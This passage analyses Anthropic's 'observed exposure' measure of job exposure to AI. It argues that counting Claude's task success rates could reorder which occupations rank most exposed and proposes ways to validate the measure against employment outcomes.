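In March 2026, Anthropic introduced another measure of job exposure, called observed exposure, in *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026). A task counts as covered if a language model could in theory double how fast people do it and if people use Claude for it enough at work. Tasks that people fully automate get full weight, and those they do jointly with Claude get half. The measure then averages across a job's tasks, weighted by the time workers spend on each. The paper does not list success rates among the measure's inputs.

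Massenkoff and McCrory used data from August and November 2025, so success rates were available for the later sample. Success may still affect their measure indirectly, because people are unlikely to keep using Claude for tasks it nearly always fails. But repeated use is a weak substitute for a success rate, since Claude seems to do relatively badly on the most common API tasks.

Counting failures could change the order of the most exposed jobs. Massenkoff and McCrory rank computer programmers first, at 75% exposure, and put data entry workers at 67%. If Claude succeeded at 61% of programmers' tasks, as it did in the software conversations, programmers' exposure would fall to about 46%. Data entry workers would then rank above them if Claude succeeded at more than about 68% of data entry tasks, which seems likely given how well it does on their main task.

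Massenkoff and McCrory use observed exposure to look for effects on employment. They found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers since late 2022, but people aged 22 to 25 had become about 14% less likely to start jobs in exposed occupations, a result that was barely statistically significant. If Claude often fails at some of the jobs in the exposed group, any effect on the others would be harder to see.

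Anthropic could test whether including success rates improves its measure of job exposure. Massenkoff and McCrory found that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 0.6 percentage points less employment growth by 2034 for every additional 10 points of observed exposure in an occupation. Repeating the comparison with effective AI coverage would show whether exposure matches the projections more closely when failures count. But the projections are also forecasts, so a better test would be whether effective coverage predicts changes in hiring and pay. Anthropic still used observed exposure in its June 2026 report when it compared Claude's use with the share of their work that people said AI could do.
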